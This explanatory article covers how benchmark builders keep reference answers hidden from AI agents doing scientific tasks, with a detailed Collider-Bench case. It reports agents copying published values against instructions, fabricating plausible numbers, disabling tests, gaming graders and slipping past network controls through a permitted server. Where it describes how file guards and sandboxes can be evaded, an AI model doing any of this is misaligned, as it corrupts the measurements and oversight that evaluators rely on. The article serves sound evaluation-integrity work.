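# Keeping hidden answers hidden when AI agents are tested on scientific tasks

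## What a scored run is and how an answer can leak into it

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it run commands, read and write files and call other programs over many steps. Researchers test such agents on scientific work by giving them a problem with a known numerical answer, hiding that answer, and comparing it with the one the agent submits. The answer may be a count of particle collisions, a ranking of competing methods or the accuracy of a trained model. Testers treat a match as evidence that the agent can carry out the analysis, but this holds only if the agent needed the analysis to get the answer. The agent may instead find the answer in its files or, if it has access, on the web, or the answer may have been in the model's training data.

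### One run from start to finish

Suppose an astronomy paper reports that 137 of 10,000 observed stars dim at regular intervals by more than one per cent. In one task from a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks), an agent must count these stars using the original brightness measurements. The reference value is 137, but the task's builders accept any count within 3 of it because careful analysts might disagree about a borderline star.

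The run begins with the harness, the software that prepares the test, starts the agent, records what it does and collects its output. The harness creates a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs on a larger computer, and copies in the instructions, the measurements and a version of the paper. These files, together with the tools and computing power available to the agent, are the workspace. The agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a layer of code that turns the text into commands and returns the results to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this layer the agent harness and notes that any test of "an agent" measures the model and the layer together.

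The agent reads the instructions, writes a script that looks for repeating dips, fixes a bug in it and gets 139. It writes 139 into an answer file, which is its submission. The harness passes the file to the evaluator, the code that does the scoring. The evaluator subtracts 137 from 139 and returns a pass because the difference of 2 is within the tolerance of 3. Throughout, the harness saves a trace, the log of the agent's messages, commands and outputs. A scored run is one such attempt, from a fresh workspace to a submission that counts.

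Real tasks can be just as simple. *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 tasks drawn from 20 published astrophysics papers. In one of the easiest, the agent must count the stars in a supplied table that meet four conditions. The expected answer is 864268. The automatic scoring compares only the agent's final values with those in the original paper, so an agent that found 864268 written down somewhere would get the same credit as one that filtered the table.

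### Why scientific answers are hard to hide

The agent usually has to read the paper to learn what analysis to do, but the paper also contains the result. Ye and colleagues therefore mask the values in each manuscript that would reveal an answer, and remove the figures. Besides numbers, the benchmark in *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026) also withholds a step-by-step procedure that experts wrote for each result, because an agent that had it would be following instructions rather than working out the method itself.

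Editing the paper does not remove the answer from other sources. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, notes that details of a single result can appear in forum posts, lecture slides and transcripts of talks, and that testers have to consider both what the model saw in training and what it can retrieve during the test. He writes that a test with web access may mostly measure retrieval if the problem has a published solution, but that testers may have no reference value to score against if it doesn't. He sees some room between these cases because papers leave out many steps, which an agent cannot look up and must work out itself. But he concedes that an agent that knows where a derivation starts and ends can produce convincing intermediate steps without deriving anything.

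Cutting the agent off from the internet altogether stops it from doing things scientists do routinely, such as consulting the literature, querying databases and installing software. Abram considers it a strength when a system recognises that a solution exists and fetches it. In a test, however, this habit can ruin the measurement. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) flagged 331 of 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research-level problems, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied from it.

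### Six routes

In the star-counting task the number 137 could reach the agent in six ways.

- Files in the workspace: the copy of the paper still gives the count in a table caption.
- The evaluator: the scoring code sits where the agent can read it, with the reference value inside.
- Scores returned during the run: the agent may submit several counts, and the responses narrow down the right one.
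- The internet: the published paper is one search away.
- The model's memory: the paper was in the training data, and the model produces 137 without opening the measurements.
- Traces of earlier runs: the log of a previous successful attempt is still in storage that the new run can read.

Testers have run into all of these. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards institute NIST, discovered that agents had found a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe a case from the testing organisation METR in which a model retrieved an answer that the scoring code had already computed. Shao and colleagues cite agents that reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback they received. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on web-search agents, illustrates leaks through previous agents' solution traces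 and through answers retrieved directly from the web. As for memory, Ye and colleagues stopped the agents from running code and made them guess at every task. Between 1.8 and 8.3 per cent of the answers were right, depending on the model, though Ye and colleagues caution that this is not a strict upper bound.

Shao and colleagues instead list five sources of exposure: published answers, hidden files, feedback, the scoring process, and regularities in how a task's data were generated. The last is not listed separately above. It fits best under the workspace, since the agent infers the answer from patterns in material the builders provided, but it is harder to spot than a stray file because a search of the container for the number 137 would find nothing.

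### Leakage and its neighbours

Leakage is any route by which information about the reference value reaches the agent before it submits. Contamination is leakage through training, before the run begins. *Glasseek* makes the same distinction, using the terms external and internal leakage.

Evaluator tampering differs from a leak because the agent doesn't need to learn the answer. It changes the scoring code, or a file that code reads, so that 5 or 5,000 would pass as readily as 137. In fabrication, the agent makes up a result without a leak or any change to the code. For example, its script keeps crashing, so it submits 140 because that looks plausible. Expert reviewers caught agents supplying such "best-guess fallback" answers in Ye and colleagues' early runs. A tolerance makes these guesses more likely to pass, because they only have to be near the reference value.

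Whether an unused leak matters depends on what one is judging. The scoring guide in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) treats an exposed answer as a possible violation even if the model ignores it. Shao and colleagues hold that an exposed file does not invalidate a run in which the agent never used it. These positions are compatible. The scoring guide is for finding defects in a task, and a task that exposes its answer needs repair whatever any one agent did. Shao and colleagues are asking about a particular score, and for that they require three links: the answer was within reach, the agent used it, and the evaluator gave credit for the result. Where they have a fair comparison they also measure the damage, as

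$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. On scales that run from 0 to 1, the worst possible gap is 1.00, and they found one of that size where an evaluator gave full marks to an empty submission. No agent had to cheat for that score to be wrong.

### What NIST counts as cheating

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives CAISI's general definition of cheating, which is when a model exploits a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation" and solves the task in a way that undermines the measurement. The paper distinguishes two kinds of cheating, "solution contamination" and "grader gaming". In solution contamination, the model gets information that improperly reveals the solution. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to earn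 a high score without doing the task as intended.

Solution contamination, as CAISI uses the term, happens during the run and excludes training, so it is leakage but not contamination in the narrower sense above. Grader gaming is broader than evaluator tampering, because a model can satisfy a badly written check without altering it. In the *Background* to its review, CAISI judges cheating by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model should have understood that intent. A model can therefore cheat without acting in bad faith or breaking a rule.

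CAISI then searched its own past logs for successful cheating. It reports every figure as a lower bound.

| Benchmark | What agents did | CAISI's category | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles with a secret string as the answer) | Searched the web for answers and walkthroughs | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (old bugs in real software) | Looked up later versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
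| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in the code to pass its tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the target server without using the specified flaw | Grader gaming | 4.80% |

The counts behind these percentages are small. Five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench tasks once. CAISI found two successful lookups, both by OpenAI's o3, and five cases of gaming, all by o4-mini. The Cybench figure comes from three runs by GPT-5 and one by o3. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, three language models scored each trace against a list of known tricks, and CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. People then checked every success that CAISI reported, which guards against false alarms but not against cheating the models missed.

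Attempts were far more common than successes. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string on at least one of Cybench's 40 tasks, and none guessed right. These low rates can't be assumed to hold for scientific tasks, because the models date from 2025 or earlier, the benchmarks cover software and security, and a secret string is much harder to guess than a count that only has to fall within a tolerance.

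### Unreachable or forbidden

The builders of the star-counting task can protect the number 137 by access control or by a rule. With access control, they make the number unreachable by deleting it from the paper, keeping the evaluator on another machine and closing the network connection. With a rule, they leave the number within reach but forbid its use, in an information policy that lists the sources an agent may and may not consult. Access control works whatever the agent tries, as long as it blocks every route to the number, while a rule works if the agent obeys it or if somebody catches the breach and discards the score.

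Several models tested on SWE-bench Verified edited the files that would test their work, but they gained nothing because the scoring system restores those files before grading. ReplicationBench shows what can happen without such a barrier. When Ye and colleagues left the answers in the manuscripts, certain agents copied values against their instructions, often after several failed attempts at the real computation, and scored upwards of 15 to 20 per cent higher as a result. After the team masked the manuscripts and improved the prompts, it saw no evidence of cheating in its final runs. The better prompts may explain part of the improvement, but the copying is good evidence that an instruction alone did not stop those agents.

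Many benchmark developers say they block agents' access to at least the most important hidden material. For example, *Collider-Bench* (2026), a set of particle-physics tasks, keeps its reference values and evaluation code from the agent during the run. It is harder to decide what else to block. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that coding tests now run fully offline, while security tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved sites because agents had legitimate uses for them. However, agents may be able to use any permitted service to get around the restrictions. Houlamy and colleagues describe agents in OpenAI's internal tests that got past network controls through a software server they were allowed to use, and that had earlier used the same server to pass notes between runs.

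Rules can also fail by being vague. CAISI told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up additional details of a security flaw, although it considered downloading the affected program's source code reasonable. An agent that read the instruction strictly was at a disadvantage against one that ignored it. CAISI has since rewritten the rule and recommends that testers state only rules they intend to enforce.

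Enforcing a rule can make it fairly close to a technical barrier. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans commands that show a software project's history, where the fix may be visible. It disables the commands if the agent's settings permit this, and otherwise searches the trace afterwards and marks a successful run as failed if either of two named commands appears. A rule with no barrier behind it supports a weaker claim. *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026) imposed no technical barrier to information in its case study and acknowledges that the study therefore "should not be interpreted as a formally blinded benchmark".

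Neither scheme works well for the model's memory. A container can't keep out what the model already contains, and breaking a rule against remembering leaves no command in the trace to search for. Builders can only choose a task whose answer the model is unlikely to have met, or measure how often it succeeds without doing the work. Rules covering the other five routes can be checked, but only by someone who has the trace. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working research systems and found that 38 per cent released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. For the rest, outsiders have no published log to check for a breach.

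## One task in detail: a particle-physics result with its answer withheld

Darius Faroughy and four colleagues released *Collider-Bench*, the set of particle-physics tasks mentioned above, in May 2026. In each of its ten tasks, an agent must predict how many collisions of a certain kind a published search should have recorded. The team controls access to the reference values by keeping them out of the workspace. But the original searches contain these values in some form, so the team also has a rule against copying them from the literature, and a language model checks afterwards whether agents did.

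### Recasting a search

At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), physicists collide protons and record what comes out of each collision. They call each record an event. To look for a new kind of particle, they work out what its events would look like, count the matching events in the data, and compare the count with the number that known processes (the background) should produce. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the LHC's detectors, reports such a search in *Search for gauge-mediated supersymmetry in events with at least one photon* (2017). In the search's most energetic category, the collaboration expected 17.6 background events and counted 24. Given the uncertainties and the counts in the other categories, it saw no sign of new physics, so it could rule out theories that predict many extra events.

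A physicist outside the collaboration may want to know whether the same data rule out some other theory. She needs the number of events this theory would have added to each category. The collaboration gets such numbers from its own detector simulation and analysis code, which outsiders typically can't use. So she uses public software to rebuild the analysis from its published description, a process physicists call recasting. She first tests the rebuilt version on a theory whose predicted counts the collaboration has published. If her numbers are close, she uses it on the theory she cares about.

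*Collider-Bench* tests only the trial on a known theory. Faroughy and colleagues regard this as the hardest step, because papers leave out details and the public tools only approximate the internal ones. Swapping in a new theory afterwards is easy by comparison. But testing this step means the answer is public, because a search qualified for the benchmark only if it came with quantitative results to score against, such as published yields (expected numbers of events) or plots from which the team could reliably read them.

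### The T5Wg task

T5Wg is physicists' name for a simplified theory in which a collision produces two gluinos, hypothetical heavy particles. In this task each gluino has a mass of 1750 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit of mass, energy and momentum in particle physics) and decays into quarks and a slightly lighter particle of 1700 GeV. Half the time the lighter particle is neutral and decays into a photon and a gravitino. Otherwise it is charged and decays into a W boson and a gravitino. So a quarter of the gluino pairs should give two photons, half should give one, and a quarter none. Gravitinos escape the detector, so physicists infer their presence from an imbalance in the momentum of everything else, which they call missing transverse momentum.

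The agent has to predict how many of these events the CMS search would have selected in each of four ranges, or bins, of $S_T^\gamma$. This quantity is the missing transverse momentum plus the transverse momentum of every photon in the event. The bins are 600–800, 800–1000, 1000–1300 and above 1300 GeV.

At the start of the run, the workspace contains the CMS paper as a PDF, a task description, working instructions, a guide to the tools, and an answer file with four entries set to null. The agent has to complete four steps to fill in those entries.

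1. Simulate the collisions. A program called MadGraph5 generates the gluino pairs, Pythia follows the particles as they radiate and combine into others, and Delphes approximates what a detector would record.
2. Write code that applies the paper's selection. For example, an event needs a photon with more than 180 GeV of transverse momentum in the central part of the detector, and more than 300 GeV of missing transverse momentum.
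3. Sort the surviving events into the four bins.
4. Convert the simulated counts into the number of events that the real dataset should contain.

For the conversion, Faroughy and colleagues give the approximate formula

$$\hat{y}_k \simeq L\,\sigma\,\beta\,\frac{N_k}{N_{\text{gen}}}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_k$ is the predicted yield in bin $k$, $L$ is the size of the dataset, $\sigma$ is the rate at which collisions produce the signal, and $\beta$ is the fraction of decays that follow the relevant path. $N_k$ is the number of simulated events in the bin, out of $N_{\text{gen}}$ generated. If $L\sigma\beta$ is 100 events and 500 of 10,000 simulated events land in a bin, the predicted yield is 5. A mistake in $\sigma$ multiplies all four answers by the same wrong factor, even if the agent has implemented the selection perfectly.

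The agent has 2.5 hours and 128 processor cores. The run ends when the agent stops, time runs out or the harness reports a fatal error, and whatever is in the answer file then is the submission. The agent must also leave its analysis code, its selected events, its simulation settings and a short report on its choices. It does not estimate the background or decide which theories the data exclude. *ColliderBench* (Palacios Schweitzer, 2026), a conference talk by one of the benchmark's builders, accordingly refers to reproducing "parts of" experimental analyses.

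Some of the instructions could mislead an agent that understands the physics. The last bin in the answer file ends at 1600 GeV, but a note in the same file says to include everything above 1300 GeV. The task description calls for yields that match the size of the real dataset, but its list of required files describes them as "relative" bin contents. The tool guide says agents can safely wait for the analysis command because it has a four-hour timeout, but the whole run is shorter than that.

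### What the workspace leaves out

A program in a container can open only the folders that the harness has mounted, meaning attached to the container. Faroughy and colleagues list five things that they do not mount during a scored run:

- the reference yields
- the evaluator's code
- private scoring metadata
- the other tasks
- files from earlier runs.

Because the evaluator is absent, the agent can't read values from the scoring code or change how it works. Separation from other tasks matters because several share a source, so work on one could help with another. A second task uses the same CMS paper with a different theory, and four more come from another CMS photon search. Leaving out earlier runs stops the agent from copying a previous attempt's histogram. The agent also receives no scores during the run, since it might use them to infer the hidden yields.

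This leaves two of the six routes in the previous section: the model's memory and the published literature. Faroughy and colleagues report no memory test like that of Ye and colleagues, who made agents guess without running code. The CMS paper has been public since 2017, so its text was probably in the models' training data. The models are perhaps less likely to have memorized the T5Wg yields, because the paper shows them only as a drawing, not in words or a table.

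### The same values in the paper

The agent has the PDF, so it doesn't need to remember that drawing. The table of yields in *Search for gauge-mediated supersymmetry in events with at least one photon* covers only the background and the data, but one figure shows the task's four bins with the T5Wg signal stacked on the background, for the same masses of 1750 and 1700 GeV. Anyone who can judge the heights in the figure can estimate the answer. Ye and colleagues removed the figures from the manuscripts in ReplicationBench, but *Collider-Bench* leaves them in and supplies a tool that turns them into images, which an agent might well need to understand the analysis.

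Another supplied tool queries HEPData, the public repository where particle physicists deposit the numbers behind their papers. It has legitimate uses, since Faroughy and colleagues allow agents to consult public records for details such as bin definitions. The only safeguard against looking up the published yields is an instruction in the task description: "Do not extract bin values from the paper's figures, tables, HEPData record, or elsewhere."

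Faroughy and colleagues write that withholding the reference values and evaluator prevents the task from reducing to information retrieval. This seems too strong, because withholding a file hides the evaluator's copy of the numbers but not the copy in the figure. Elsewhere they acknowledge this and say they added a judge because the values are publicly available.

The instruction also doesn't clearly cover information that is close to the answer. CMS's web page for the same search includes a cutflow for the T5Wg theory at these masses, which is a table of how many signal events remain after each selection step. It uses the same dataset size as the task. Recasters use cutflows to find the step where their own version goes wrong, and Faroughy and colleagues explicitly allow agents to look up "validation information". But an agent that finds its total is half the published one could double every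 bin to match. It would not have copied a bin value, but it would have taken the overall scale, which the task was supposed to test, from the literature. The rule that submitted yields must come from the agent's own recast arguably forbids this, but the instruction about bin values does not clearly forbid it.

### From four numbers to a score

The evaluator compares the submitted histogram $\hat{y}$ with the reference histogram $y^*$ by the relative $L^2$ distance,

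$$d(\hat{y},y^*)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_k(\hat{y}_k-y_k^*)^2}{\sum_k (y_k^*)^2}}.$$

It squares the error in each bin, adds the squares, and divides by the sum of the squared reference values before taking the root. A perfect match gives 0, and a submission of all zeros gives 1. There is no upper limit. Faroughy and colleagues also report the normalization error, which compares only the totals $\hat{Y}$ and $Y^*$ over all the bins:

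$$\delta_{\text{norm}}=\frac{|\hat{Y}-Y^*|}{Y^*}.$$

They count a prediction as accurate if $d$ is below 0.33. Suppose, for example, that the reference is 2, 4, 4 and 8 events. The squares add up to 100, so the denominator is 10 after taking the square root.

| Submission | Bins | $d$ | $\delta_{\text{norm}}$ | Below 0.33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the reference | 2, 4, 4, 8 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
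| Lowest bin lost | 0, 4, 4, 8 | 0.20 | 0.11 | Yes |
| Every bin 50% too high | 3, 6, 6, 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Four events in the wrong bin | 2, 4, 8, 4 | 0.57 | 0 | No |
| All zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |

An agent can miss a small bin entirely and still pass, because the large bins dominate the distance. Faroughy and colleagues defend this weighting by arguing that recasters usually care more about the bulk of the events than about sparse bins. The normalization error alone would not reveal the four misplaced events, since the total is right. Copying gets the best score in the table, and even a rough reading of a published plot could pass if it came within about a third of the true values, so a good score alone is not evidence that the agent ran a simulation.

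The team tested six models three times on each task. It ran the Claude models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) in Claude Code, the GPT models in Codex and DeepSeek-V4 in ForgeCode. These programs let a model work in a terminal. The table gives the mean distances on T5Wg and their spread over the runs. The shape distance is calculated after rescaling both histograms to a total of 1, so errors in the overall number of events don't affect it.

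| Model | Distance $d$ | Shape distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.13 ± 0.08 | 0.02 ± 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.50 ± 0.45 | 0.25 ± 0.37 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.51 ± 0.38 | 0.12 ± 0.17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 ± 0.46 | 0.15 ± 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.19 ± 0.04 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 (one run) | 1.53 (one run) |

Only GPT-5.5 has a mean below the threshold. Most of the others got the proportions between the bins roughly right but the total wrong. Faroughy and colleagues found this pattern across the benchmark. Agents looked up a production rate for the wrong process or mass, mixed incompatible conventions, or computed the right rate but didn't apply it to the histogram.

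T5Wg is one of the easier tasks. Of the ten tasks, GPT-5.5 has a mean distance below 0.33 on three, Opus 4.7 on two, Sonnet 4.6 on one, and the other models on none. Newer models have come out since, so these figures are a better guide to the benchmark in spring 2026 than to what agents can do now.

### The provenance judge

In a provenance audit after each run, another model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks whether the submitted numbers came from the work the agent says produced them. It returns one of three verdicts.

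- **Passed:** the values trace back to a genuine attempt at simulation and analysis, however wrong they are.
- **Failed:** the agent submitted nothing that the evaluator can score, for example because time ran out with the entries still null.
- **Fabricated:** the agent submitted values as if it had computed them, but they do not trace back to a complete pipeline.

The third verdict covers both invented numbers and values copied from public sources, so it is broader than fabrication as the previous section uses the term.

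The judge passed 87 per cent of 364 runs, failed 6 per cent and called 6 per cent fabricated (the percentages don't add up to 100 because of rounding). Six models making three attempts at each of ten tasks would produce only 180 runs. The team also ran a variant of every task that asks only for the shape of the histogram, which would account for most of the other runs.

Haiku 4.5 produced the majority of the fabricated submissions, and DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.4-mini produced smaller numbers. On T5Wg, Haiku's average rests on a single run because the judge flagged the other two. (The team leaves flagged runs out of the averages, which affects how the models compare.) Faroughy and colleagues describe three typical patterns:

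- The agent wrote fallback values directly into its code.
- It drew numbers from a made-up probability distribution instead of running the simulation chain.
- It turned to the published yields after its own selection had left no events at all.

The third pattern resembles what Ye and colleagues saw, where agents copied after failing at the real computation. Faroughy and colleagues do not say how many of the roughly 22 flagged runs involved copying, so the 6 per cent can't be taken as the rate at which agents broke the rule against extracting values. The rate of detected copying is presumably lower, since two of the three patterns involve no copying.

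Telling an invented distribution from an acceptable approximation takes some judgment. In a separate experiment, the team removed Delphes, the detector simulation, and reran the tasks with GPT-5.5. The agent noticed that the tool was missing, wrote a simplified replacement in Python, and scored about as well as before on several tasks. Faroughy and colleagues treat this as a reasonable adaptation. The difference seems to be that this agent still simulated the collisions and approximated one step, whereas the flagged agents skipped the simulation and presented their output as if they had run it.

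A run can pass even when the agent has found an error in the simulation that produced its numbers. In one run, Opus 4.7 discovered that the detector simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible. It fixed the error, but the corrected simulation did not finish before the submission, so the final yields came from the broken version. The judge passed the run, correctly under its definition, because the yields did come from a simulation.

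### How far to trust the verdicts

Faroughy and colleagues report no error rate for the judge, no comparison with human reviewers, and no test on runs where they knew the agent had copied. CAISI, by contrast, had people check every case of successful cheating it reported.

A modest error rate in the judge could considerably change the estimated number of fabricated runs. If, for illustration, the judge caught half of all fabricated runs and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the honest ones, about 7 of the 22 flagged runs would be honest, and the true number of fabricated runs would be about 31, half of them undetected. If the judge almost never erred, the true number would be close to 22, and the published figures are consistent with either case.

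The judge sees the agent's final histogram, code and report, but only a 50,000-character extract of the session log, which gives some reason for caution. If the agent looked at a published value in a part that the extract omits, the judge has to infer this from the files. The judge also sees the hidden reference values, which Faroughy and colleagues say it uses only to detect leakage. An exact match with these values suggests copying, because random variation makes it very unlikely that an honest simulation would reproduce a published histogram exactly. The values are less help when an agent has read an approximate value from a plot, since a good simulation would also land nearby.

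The judge can affect scores as well as verdicts. If an agent computed bin values but never wrote them into the answer file, the judge can recover them from the trace, and the benchmark then scores the recovered values. This is fair to an agent that missed only the last step. But a trace may contain several histograms from successive versions of the analysis, in which case the judge chooses which one to score with the right answer in view. Hiding the reference from the judge during this step would keep it from influencing that choice.

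The scores give some evidence about copying that doesn't depend on the judge. GPT-5.5's 0.13 on T5Wg is good enough to raise the suspicion that the agent read the figure. But its mean distances on the four tasks from the other CMS photon search were worse, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79. The team chose all its sources for having published results to score against, so an agent that routinely copied would probably have done much better on those four tasks. This makes systematic copying by GPT-5.5 unlikely, which agrees with the judge's nearly perfect pass rate for that model, but it can't rule out copying in a single run.

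### A baseline that could check its answers

The pass threshold of 0.33 comes from an expert baseline, in which a physicist worked through each task with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. The model wrote most of the code, while the physicist chose the next step, checked whether results were plausible and made decisions such as which production rate to use. Faroughy and colleagues used the pair's worst distance on any task as the threshold for every task. They call this deliberately lenient, since an autonomous agent only has to match the weakest supervised result.

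But the pair also compared its final yields with the reference values. The physicist's role included deciding whether a discrepancy came from the approximate detector simulation or from a mistake in the code, which requires knowing that there is a discrepancy. For the invented submission above in which every bin is 50 per cent too high, a physicist with the reference would see 3, 6, 6 and 12 next to 2, 4, 4 and 8 and immediately suspect the production rate. An autonomous agent has only its own four numbers, which look reasonable. The autonomous agents kept making errors in the total, which are the errors such a comparison exposes most readily.

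The baseline is sound for one of its purposes, which was to establish that public software can reproduce the published results at all. Comparing with those results is the only way to find out. Recasters also do this in their ordinary work, where nobody hides the published yields during validation. In this respect, the rule makes the agents' task harder than the normal job.

The comparison between agents and experts is less well supported. Faroughy and colleagues conclude that autonomous agents do not yet match "the reliability and judgment of an expert-supervised workflow". Opus 4.7 does perform worse alone, averaging below 0.33 on two tasks, whereas with a physicist it reached 0.33 or better on all ten. However, the physicist had expertise and could also see the answers, and the published results do not separate the effects of the two. They also do not report how often the pair revised its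 analysis after a comparison, or what its distances were beforehand.

A physicist who supervised the same tasks without seeing the reference values would provide a fairer threshold. It might well be higher than 0.33, and some runs that now count as inaccurate would then pass. Showing the agents their discrepancies would also make the comparison fairer, but an agent could then calculate the hidden values from its own yields and how far each one is off.

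## Separating the evaluator and reference values from the workspace

Collider-Bench withholds its reference yields and evaluator by not mounting the folders that contain them. Other benchmarks have used a folder that the instructions don't mention, a guard that refuses certain file requests, a second container, or a grader that starts only after the run ends. How well each design works depends partly on whether the builder wants to stop the agent from reading the answer, reading the scoring code, or changing that code.

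### Why values, code and edits need separate protection

In the star-counting task, an agent that can read the reference value of 137 can submit it without opening the brightness measurements. It can do the same if it can read anything that easily reveals the number, such as a list of the 137 stars. Builders therefore have to keep the value and any such information unreadable until the agent has submitted.

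Scoring code often contains the answer. Even when it doesn't, it is worth hiding because it shows which properties of a submission earn credit, and an agent can aim for those instead of doing the task. This matters most when the evaluator tests a program. An agent that knows the tests try a function on five particular inputs can write a function that handles only those five. *SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific software tasks, includes hidden checks for such hard-coded solutions. The checks would be much less useful if agents could read them.

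Builders have to prevent the agent from editing the evaluator even if the code is public, because an agent that can edit it can cheat without learning anything from it. In many machine-learning tasks, the agent needs a copy of the scoring code to measure its progress on practice data. This is harmless as long as the final score comes from another copy that the agent can't alter. Hiding a file doesn't necessarily protect it from edits, because operating systems control reading and writing separately.

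| Material | Should the agent be able to read it? | Should the agent be able to change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference values and test labels | No | No |
| Code that produces the final score | Preferably not | No |
| Practice copy of the scoring code | Yes | Yes, without effect on the score |
| Instructions, input data and public tests | Yes | Only in its own copy |

### Protection inside the agent's own environment

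The easiest design puts the answers in a folder that the instructions don't mention, often with a name that ordinary file listings skip. This keeps an agent from finding the answers by chance, but does little to stop one that searches for them. Agents routinely list and search their files when they start a task, and CAISI's agents found a solution that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

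Builders sometimes keep sensitive files close to the agent because the test environment needs them to run. In *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) turned real condensed-matter measurements into 37 laboratory tasks with virtual instruments. The agent might set a magnetic field and ask for a voltage. The instrument's driver, the program that operates it, then looks up the recorded data and returns an interpolated reading. The driver therefore needs data that the agent is supposed to obtain by measuring. The task directory also has a hidden folder with the grading criteria and any reference answer.

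In some runs, a guard inside the harness protected these files. When code tried to open one, the guard checked the chain of function calls that led to the request. It allowed requests from the instrument driver and returned a permission error for requests from code that the agent wrote in its notebook.

Cai and colleagues call this guard "best-effort", which seems right, because it runs in the same process as the code it restricts and covers only the kinds of request that its programmers anticipated. The software also scans the agent's code for dangerous patterns before running it. Cai and colleagues have not tested the scanner against deliberate evasion, and they accept that a program designed to evade it could in principle succeed. Guards of this kind are probably quite effective against an agent that opens a file merely because it is there, but they give much weaker assurance against one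 that tries to work around the error.

File permissions are stronger because the operating system enforces them no matter which program requests the file. A builder can run the agent and the evaluator under separate user accounts and deny the agent's account access to the answers. *MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a system in which several language-model agents propose and test improvements to machine-learning programs. For image and language tasks, these programs run with the network off and read their data through a file system that enforces permissions. In a text-prediction task, the location of the validation text is blank inside the sandbox, and a scorer outside reads the real file.

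File permissions protect the answers only if the agent's account has limited rights. Scientific tasks often require unusual software, and the easiest way to let an agent install it is to grant the agent administrator rights, which normally override file permissions. A shared environment also has shared temporary folders, caches and background programs, and the builder has to set permissions correctly on all of them.

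### A second container for the answers

In the remaining runs of the instrument benchmark, Cai and colleagues used a sidecar, a second container that runs alongside the agent's. They mounted the answer directory only in the sidecar, which also runs the instrument server. The agent requests a measurement from the server and gets a reading back. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps a separate list of mounted folders for each container. The answer directory isn't on the list for the agent's container, so no program in that container can open it, even with administrator rights there. To reach the answers, an agent would have to break out of its container, which is much harder than finding a gap in a file guard.

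The sidecar still has to respond to the agent, so its responses could expose the answers. Cai and colleagues say that the agent can reach the hidden material only through tools "designed not to return it". The builder therefore has to check a short list of tools instead of every possible file request. Tools that run code deserve the most attention. One of the benchmark's tools executes notebook code that the agent has written. If that code runs in the sidecar, the agent's programs and the answers are in one container again, and the builder still needs a guard or permissions on the sidecar's side.

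One of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of how much a breach could help an agent. To find out why agents did poorly at analysis, Cai and colleagues removed the instruments and gave them the recorded data directly. The share of analysis criteria that the agents met rose by an average of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 it rose from 0.46 to 0.79. An agent that got around the guard and read the data files would have much the same advantage, since it too would have clean data and no measurements to plan. There is no sign that any agent did this. But the overall results pool 1,850 runs, some behind the guard and some behind the sidecar, and the two groups do not offer the same assurance that the data stayed hidden.

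Many tasks don't need a sidecar because the agent can work from a fixed set of files. *The AI Neuroscientist* (2026) presents a benchmark of this kind, in which agents analyse recordings of blood oxygenation in the brain. Agents that write their own code run in containers with only the task inputs, which they can read but not change, and a folder for results mounted. The containers don't include the labels, the reference implementations or files from other runs. Because there is no answer service, the builder doesn't have to check one for leaks.

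Separation can also protect the grader from the agent's environment. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 tasks from biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. The agents worked in containers that came with the necessary software libraries but had no reference solutions or internet access. A language model then graded the submitted workflow and outputs in a separate environment, with no access to the agent's container, so anything the agent had altered or left running there could not affect the grading. The submission itself still could, because a language model reads it as text and may respond to instructions written into it.

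### Starting the grader after submission

Xu and colleagues go further by withholding the private tests until the agent has finished. Their benchmark has 119 tasks from 98 public code repositories in 20 scientific fields. In one task, the agent must reconcile two descriptions of the same crystal so that both give the same physical energy.

1. The agent gets a copy of the software, a description of the problem, the scientific background it needs and some public tests.
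2. It changes the code, using the public tests to find mistakes, and submits its changes as a patch.
3. The harness opens a separate evaluator container and only then mounts the private tests.
4. The evaluator runs the public and private tests on the patched software. A task counts as solved only if every private test passes.

Adding the private tests only after the agent submits its answer protects against mistakes in the other safeguards. If a builder sets a permission wrongly or provides a carelessly designed tool, the agent still can't find the tests, because no container it can reach has them while it is working. By the time they are added, the agent can no longer revise its answer.

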